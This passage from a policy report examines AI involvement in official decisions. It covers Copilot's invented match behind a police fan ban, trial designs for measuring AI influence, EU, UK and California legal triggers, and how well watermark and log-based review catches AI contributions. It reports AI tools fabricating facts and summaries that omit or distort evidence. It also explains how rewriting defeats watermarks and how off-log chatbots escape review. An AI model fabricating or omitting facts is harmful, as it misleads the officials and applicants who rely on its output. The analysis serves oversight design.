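Copilot may have influenced the decision beyond the match it invented. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. On 10 October, six days before the advisory group recommended the ban, police sent the group a letter that included some claims officers had found through an AI search. Cooke found that the 16 October briefing did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but added that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. Because the committee did not identify all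 the claims that came from Copilot, outsiders cannot judge how much of the case against the fans depended on them.

The force also made errors without AI. For example, its report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the true number was 1,200 and that they had given the 5,000 figure for a match in Paris. If people's false claims would have persuaded the force on their own, removing Copilot's claims would not have changed its recommendation.

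Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police assessment. Officers who already favoured a ban might have found other support for it if Copilot had returned nothing. But Copilot's claims could also have helped form that view. The force had planned for Maccabi fans to attend, and changed its position after a meeting with Dutch police on 1 October and a review of official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who took handwritten notes disposed of them after writing them up in an email. Investigators therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, let alone how the force would have acted without Copilot.

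Whether the AI output changed the decision also depends on which decision is meant. The invented match was not in the briefing before the 16 October advice, but it was in the report for the 24 October reconsideration. The Independent Office for Police Conduct announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford and four others over their conduct. It described the 24 October report as having "underpinned" the ban, while Cooke dated the original decision to 16 October. Both can be true if the report helped keep an existing ban in place.

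According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report recommended strong quality checks on police intelligence produced with AI's help. Such checks could catch another invented match, but would not show whether correcting it had changed the outcome.

### Measuring the effect across many cases

A council that handles many similar applications can measure an AI tool's average effect with a randomised trial. For each application, it could randomly choose whether the manager gets tool A's summary or a caseworker's. If the refusal rates differed by more than chance would explain, the council could attribute the difference to the type of summary.

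The trial would need to be large. Suppose managers refuse 30% of 500 applications with AI summaries and 25% of 500 with caseworkers' summaries. The difference is five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5, so the AI summaries might have had no effect. The council would need about 1,250 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

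Even a precise average can't show how many decisions the tool changed. If the true refusal rates are 30% with the AI summaries and 25% without them, the summaries might turn five approvals per 100 applications into refusals and change no other decisions. At the other extreme, they might cause all 30 refusals and prevent the 25 that managers would otherwise have made, changing 55 decisions. The extreme case is implausible, but the refusal rates alone cannot rule it out.

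If a manager refused an applicant a permit after reading an AI summary, the rates imply a chance of at least 5 in 30, or 17%, that she would have received one without the summary. The chance could be much higher if the summaries also turned many refusals into approvals. The council would need more information about her case to narrow the range.

Managers could also carry habits from one group to the other. If they learned from AI summaries to look for a single walking distance, they might do the same when reading a caseworker's summary, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect. The council could avoid this by assigning managers, not applications, to the two groups, but it would then need many managers. It should also run the trial before using the tool everywhere. Once an AI summary is part of every decision, as Open Rights Group reported for asylum cases, the council has no current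 cases without one for comparison.

The council can also record a manager's provisional decision before he sees the AI output. If he writes "grant", reads tool A's summary and then refuses, the change is unusually direct evidence that the summary influenced that case. But people sometimes change their minds just because they look at a case twice, so the council should also have managers reconsider some cases without AI output. If 8% of decisions changed after an AI summary and 3% changed after a second look alone, the summaries would account for a net increase of five percentage points in changed decisions.

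The manager can record a useful first judgement only if he has enough information to make one. In the parking case, the manager read tool A's summary instead of the file. Making him read the file first would lose most of the time the tool saves, so the council might require this only for a random sample of cases.

For a past case, the council could ask other managers to repeat the decision, perhaps ten with the original memo and ten with a version that includes the consultant's letter. If eight refused the permit with the original memo and two with the letter, the omission would clearly matter to many managers. The council still would not know whether it mattered to the manager who refused the application. It would be simpler to add the letter to the file and decide the application again, which would correct the mistake without anyone having to prove what he would have done.

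## Oversight triggers that depend on AI involvement

Deciding the parking application again would correct the mistake, but a council cannot decide every application twice. It needs an oversight trigger to select cases for further review. Several laws already contain triggers that depend on AI involvement, and different facts activate them.

Three of these laws concern how much of a decision a person made: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; its British counterpart; and a set of California privacy regulations. The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk rules depend instead on a system's purpose, and its Article 50 depends on how a text was produced.

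| Rule | What it turns on | Contribution concerned | Evidence that could show it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether automated processing alone produced the decision | Effect | How closely outcomes follow the tool's output | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision | Effect | What the person read, and whether they could and did disagree | February 2026 |
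| California's privacy regulations | Whether technology replaced or substantially replaced human judgement | Effect | The decision-maker's training, reading and powers | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 6 | Whether the system's purpose includes materially influencing certain decisions | Expected effect | The provider's instructions and sales material, and office practice | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Whether AI generated or substantially altered a text | Wording | Watermark or signed metadata | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on the market |
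| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Whether someone published AI text on a matter of public interest without human review | Wording | Drafts, review procedures and the name of the responsible editor | August 2026 |

None of these rules depends on whether a particular fact came from an AI system, which is what a reviewer of the parking memo most needs to know. Only the British rule applies to the English council, but the others are easier to follow if we imagine the same case in an EU town or a California company.

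### Decisions made "solely" by automated means

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for laws that authorise such decisions and for explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" means that a decision falls outside the rule if even one person signs it. The rule would then clearly not cover the parking refusal, which passed through a caseworker and a manager.

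In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

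After SCHUFA, an early step in a decision chain can count as the decision even if a person signs at the end. It is doubtful that tool A's summary could qualify, because a credit score points to an outcome, while a summary of a medical file need not. The summary would be much closer to a credit score if tool A ended each one with "criteria met" or "criteria not met".

To show that managers drew strongly on such a verdict, an applicant would need figures from many cases. If managers refused 97 of 100 applications that tool A had labelled "criteria not met", they may have relied heavily on the tool, or the tool may have been accurate and careful managers would have refused the same people anyway. The cases where the tool was wrong are more informative. If managers followed it in nine out of ten of those, they were probably not checking. Testing the memo for a watermark would not show how strongly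 managers relied on the verdict.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A draft circulated among member states appeared to drop those amendments, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The member states agreed on their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing wording applies until those negotiations end.

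### Human involvement in British and Californian law

The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of a person). The Act allows solely automated decisions more freely than before but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. Those limits would cover the parking case because the decision uses health data.

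California's regulations are more specific about what a person has to do. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that a person used as a key factor in deciding, but the final version dropped this. The regulations apply to businesses making significant decisions about, for example, jobs, housing, loans and health care. Those already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

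The manager in the parking case had the authority to grant the permit, so he would pass the last part of California's test. Whether he knew how to interpret the summary depends on whether anyone had told him that tool A sometimes leaves out documents. The requirement to review other relevant information is the hardest to judge, because he read the therapist's report, which was in the memo, but never opened the medical file that contained the consultant's letter.

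The British and Californian tests measure the person's contribution, so evidence of AI wording is barely relevant to them. A manager who receives a memo written entirely by AI can be meaningfully involved if he checks every claim against the file. He would not be if he approved a tool's recommendation without reading it, even if AI wrote none of the memo. A record that he had the memo open for two minutes would be good evidence that he did little, but a record of an hour would be weaker evidence that he did much, because he might have left it open without reading it.

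### Material influence under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, which might cover a disabled-parking permit. Providers and users of high-risk systems have duties that include human oversight. A listed system can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (AI Act, quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). To qualify, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment.

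Nobody applies this test to individual decisions, although it sounds like a test of effect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system can be high-risk without having been used. The council could therefore find out whether tool A is high-risk without reading any memos, and proving that the summary had changed the refusal would not settle the question.

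Tool B would probably qualify for the exemption as a system that improves finished human work. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists help with language or formatting among the uses that the draft treats as not materially influencing a decision. The list also includes organising information, but tool A may not qualify on that basis because its summary determines which parts of a file the manager sees. BRCC notes that how people actually make decisions remains relevant, particularly where they systematically rely on AI output. Under the Act, a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and evaluating someone's health by automated means can be profiling. A summary that states how far an applicant "can walk" comes close to such an evaluation.

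The exemption for language help has a weakness, since polishing sometimes adds points that the human text never made, as Zou and colleagues found with peer reviews. A tool's purpose is easier to establish than its effect on a particular memo, but the two can differ.

According to the draft, as quoted by Data Protection Report, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Freshfields explains that human oversight doesn't change what the system is for, although what the human does may support an argument that the system only does preparatory work.

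Mondaq reports that, under the draft, regulators should also treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This would stop a company from splitting a high-risk tool into harmless-looking parts. The rule fits AI agents that pass work to one another better than it fits the council's tools, because tools A and B come from different providers and only the caseworker's copying connects them.

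A caseworker may use a general chatbot to summarise files. Under the European Commission's draft, that chatbot can itself count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them.

All of this is provisional, because the guidelines are a draft and even the final version will not bind the courts. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as tool A. High-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

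### Which AI text must carry a mark

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act is already in force and requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable and mark it in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, so that period has just ended. A breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

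The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain which text the law covers, and a code of practice from June describes how to mark it. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as a way of showing compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. A provider that doesn't sign has to prove that its own methods are adequate.

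The guidelines set the threshold at changes to the substance, meaning or style of a text. Applying this threshold to steps that might occur in the parking case gives these results.

| Step | Must the provider mark the output? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A summarises the medical file | Yes | The guidelines list AI summaries as a change in meaning |
| An AI tool copies walking distances from the file into a table | No | It extracts and structures data without summarising |
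| Tool B corrects spelling and grammar | No | Standard editing |
| Tool B rewrites the memo with a new structure, style and meaning | Yes | The change goes beyond minor corrections |
| An AI tool translates the consultant's letter | No | The guidelines list translation as a minor alteration |
| One AI agent sends notes on the file to another | No | No person sees the output |
| An AI tool reasons step by step before answering | No | Intermediate steps are not finished content |
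| An AI tool writes the code for the application form | No | Source code is excluded |
| An AI tool drafts a two-sentence refusal | No | The code requires watermarks only above 200 tokens |

Some of the unmarked steps could be just as harmful as the marked ones. If the tool that fills the table leaves out the consultant's "30 metres", the manager misses the same fact he missed because of tool A's summary. A mistranslated letter could mislead him too. The exemptions suit the law's stated purpose, which is to help people distinguish AI content from other content and avoid deception, but they are a less useful guide to which steps matter to a decision.

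The treatment of AI agents matters more as offices automate their work. Suppose one agent reads the medical file, a second summarises it, a third compares the summary with the criteria and a fourth drafts the memo for the manager. Only the memo needs a mark, because no person sees the other outputs. If the second agent drops the consultant's letter, the mark on the memo will show at most that AI wrote it.

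Providers also do not have to keep what the guidelines call "a full provenance chain", a history of where content came from and how it changed. The code encourages them to record more when they can. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the suggested details: the AI system, its provider, the model version, the time and the type of operation. The type of operation would help the council most, since it could distinguish summaries from spelling corrections. But the code treats logging as a supplementary measure that cannot satisfy the law on its own, so a provider can comply fully and leave the council with only a watermark.

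There is also no fixed standard for how well that watermark must survive. The European Commission's guidelines require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers start by testing their own methods. A summary could therefore lawfully carry a watermark that is usually undetectable after one rewrite.

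The two documents differ on who should have access to detectors. The guidelines require the means of detection to be available to people who may encounter the content, which seems to include the applicant. According to PLMJ, however, the code restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. The restriction has a reasonable basis, since someone without training could mistake a weak score for proof. Under the code, an applicant would have to find a regulator, researcher or civil society group willing to run the test for her.

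Someone checking an unfamiliar memo does not know which provider's detector to use. Providers that sign the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the options: a shared interface that sends each query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content that names the detector, a joint detection service, or something equally effective. This should spare the council from approaching each provider in turn, but it will not restore a signal that the caseworker has edited away.

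### Published text and human review

The fourth paragraph of Article 50 requires an organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest to disclose, with a label people can see, that AI generated or altered it. Neither the memo nor the refusal letter would need a label, because the guidelines do not treat internal documents and private correspondence as published. The rule therefore does not help the person with the strongest interest in knowing about tool A. An AI-written report about the council's parking permits would need a label if the council put it on its website.

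The council could avoid the label by having people review the report and taking editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, contrasts this exemption with Claude's watermark, which also marks human text that Claude has only corrected. The contrast is accurate, but it compares an invisible mark with a visible label, and the exemption requires more than a named person's signature. Under the guidelines, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling, giving cursory approval or having another AI system review the text does not count.

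The exemption also no longer applies if tool B changes the report's substance after an official has checked it. The parking memo shows why this is sensible. If the caseworker had checked every sentence and tool B had then turned "walked 100 metres in one test" into "can walk 100 metres", the manager would have read a sentence that the caseworker had not checked.

As Freshfields notes, the code requires organisations to name the person with editorial responsibility and document their review procedures, but not to record each review. This keeps the burden low for a newspaper that publishes hundreds of items a day. However, an organisation may have no evidence that anyone read a particular text, even though the guidelines do not accept a written policy alone as a review. An organisation that wants to be able to defend itself later has good reason to keep more records than the code requires.

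### How much a watermark trigger misses

Article 50 makes watermarks common enough that a council might use them to decide which cases to review. Suppose the council makes 1,000 decisions and AI made a material contribution to 300 of them. The council tests every memo with a detector that flags 40% of those 300 and 1% of the other 700. A 40% detection rate is near the top of the range that Huo and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text after one plain rewrite, so it is a generous estimate for a memo that has been rewritten twice.

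The detector flags 120 of the 300 cases with a material AI contribution and 7 of the 700 without one, or 127 in all. About 94% of the flags are therefore correct. A random selection of 127 cases would contain about 38 with a material AI contribution, so the detector gives reviewers roughly three times as many.

The other 873 cases are the problem. They include the 180 that the detector missed, so AI contributed materially to about 21% of the decisions that escape review. Before the test the figure was 30%. In general, the share among unflagged cases is

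p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of all decisions with a material AI contribution, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. To bring the figure down from 21% to 5%, the council would need a detection rate of about 88%. A rule that exempted unflagged cases from review because they are "free of AI" would be wrong about one time in five.

The detector finds AI wording, but even these figures assume that it finds material AI contributions. Suppose tool B also rewords 400 of the other 700 memos without affecting their substance, and the detector finds tool B's mark in 60% of them, adding 240 flags. With 3 false positives from the remaining 300 memos, the detector now flags 363 cases, only a third of which have a material AI contribution. The share among the unflagged cases is 28%, close to the 30% among all cases. The detector would have correctly identified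 AI wording in those 240 cases, but the wording does not show whether AI contributed materially to the memo.

Interoperable detection could worsen the problem because each extra key adds false positives. If a shared service ran ten detectors with independent 1% false positive rates on every memo, the original example would have about 67 false flags instead of 7. A service that used a signpost to pick the right detector would avoid this, but one that tried every key would need much stricter thresholds.

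Any trigger based on AI involvement also becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If every decision involved a summary tool, as Open Rights Group reported of asylum cases, even a perfect detector would not help anyone choose which ones to review.

### Other ways to choose cases

A council could base its trigger on logged tool use, missing records or what is at stake for the applicant, or it could pick cases at random. To compare these options, suppose a careful review takes half an hour because the reviewer has to open the medical file. Suppose also that the council's logs cover 90% of decisions with a material AI contribution, and record minor or unused AI help in half of the decisions without one. Finally, suppose that 15% of files have missing records and managers refuse 30% of applications, at the same rates whether or not AI was involved.

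| Trigger | Cases reviewed | Of these, with a material AI contribution | Hours of review | Would it select the parking refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected watermark | 127 | 120 | 64 | Perhaps, because of tool B's mark |
| Logged tool use | 620 | 270 | 310 | Yes, if either tool was connected to the log |
| Missing record | 150 | 45 | 75 | Only if someone noticed the gap before the draft memo |
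| Refusal, whatever its origin | 300 | 90 | 150 | Yes |
| Random audit of one case in ten | 100 | 30 | 50 | One chance in ten |

A trigger based on logged tool use catches the most AI contributions, since later rewriting does not erase a log entry. It also flags the most cases where AI did nothing important. If the council could spare only 100 hours, reviewers would have less than ten minutes for each of the 620 cases. Recording what each tool did would let the council exclude minor corrections. If 250 of the 350 unimportant entries were spelling and grammar corrections, excluding them would leave 370 cases, or 185 hours of review. However, some edits logged as corrections will have changed the substance, and reviewers would miss them.

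The 30 contributions missing from the log may be the ones that most need checking. They would come from tools outside the council's system, such as a chatbot on a personal phone, that nobody had assessed for use on medical files. A trigger based on the log also gives caseworkers a reason to use a private chatbot instead of an approved tool, because doing so avoids a review.

The main benefit of treating a missing record as a reason for review is that it removes some of the reward for leaving records out, since people can no longer avoid scrutiny that way. In the example, 45 of the 150 cases this rule flags involve AI, the same 30% as among all cases, so it finds AI contributions no more often than chance. It would do better only if gaps were more common where people had used AI. Some of the people reviewed will have done nothing wrong, such as a therapist who writes reports by hand. The rule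 also misses retyped AI text, which leaves no gap in the log.

Reviewing all refusals requires no evidence of AI involvement. Only 90 of the 300 cases would have a material AI contribution, but the other 210 reviews could still catch errors, because people also misread files and leave out letters. West Midlands Police, for instance, made several false claims about the Maccabi match without help from Copilot. Most of the legal triggers already select decisions by their stakes first and then narrow the selection by AI involvement. Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, California's regulations only to significant decisions, and the AI Act's high-risk list only to certain areas of life.

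A stakes-based trigger can fail in its own ways. One that covers only refusals misses permits that the council wrongly granted, and it gives a busy manager a reason to approve doubtful applications, since approvals bring no further work. Someone also has to decide what counts as high stakes, and a parking permit that looks minor to the council may determine whether the applicant can get to work.

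Random audits are cheap and hard to avoid, but they would leave nine in ten wrongful refusals uncorrected. They are mainly useful for measuring how often serious errors occur. If auditors find such errors in 8 of 100 randomly chosen cases, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. Random audits can also test the other triggers. In a random sample of 100 cases that the watermark detector had not flagged, about 21 should have a material AI contribution. The auditors would need drafts, logs and interviews to find them, since running the same detector again would only repeat its misses.

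The council could also combine the last two triggers. Reviewing all 300 refusals and a random tenth of the 700 approvals would take 185 hours, the same as the narrower version of the log-based trigger. This would cover every refusal without anyone having to prove where a sentence came from. Evidence of AI use would still help the reviewer decide what to check. If she learned that tool A had summarised the file, she would know to look for documents the summary had left out.

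### Reviews that amount to a signature

Choosing the right cases achieves little if reviewers miss the errors. Suppose 30 of the 300 decisions with a material AI contribution contain a serious AI error, spread evenly among them. The watermark trigger sends 12 of these errors to a reviewer. If reviewers notice half of them, the council corrects 6 and leaves 24. Doubling the rate at which reviewers notice errors would help as much as doubling the watermark's detection rate, and might be easier.

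What the reviewer reads matters at least as much as how long they spend on it. A reviewer who spent an hour on the parking memo alone would not learn about the consultant's letter, so a second official who signs off after reading only the memo adds very little protection.

Over-flagging makes empty reviews more likely. When two flags in three lead nowhere, as in the example where tool B reworded hundreds of memos, reviewers have reason to expect the same of the next one. They may then approve cases faster, and the council's statistics will still show that it reviewed every flagged decision.

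The council could measure how often reviewers change a decision, but a rate of 1% could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the decisions are good. A more direct test would be to mix in invented applications whose summaries leave out a decisive document, and count how many of the omissions reviewers find. If they find 6 out of 20, their true success rate with such errors is probably between 15% and 50%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that reviews miss many omissions. The test takes staff time, and the council would have to make sure that no invented case reached the real permit system.

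Having each reviewer list the source documents they opened would take less work. For the parking refusal, an honest list containing only the memo would show the council at once that nobody had looked for the missing letter.
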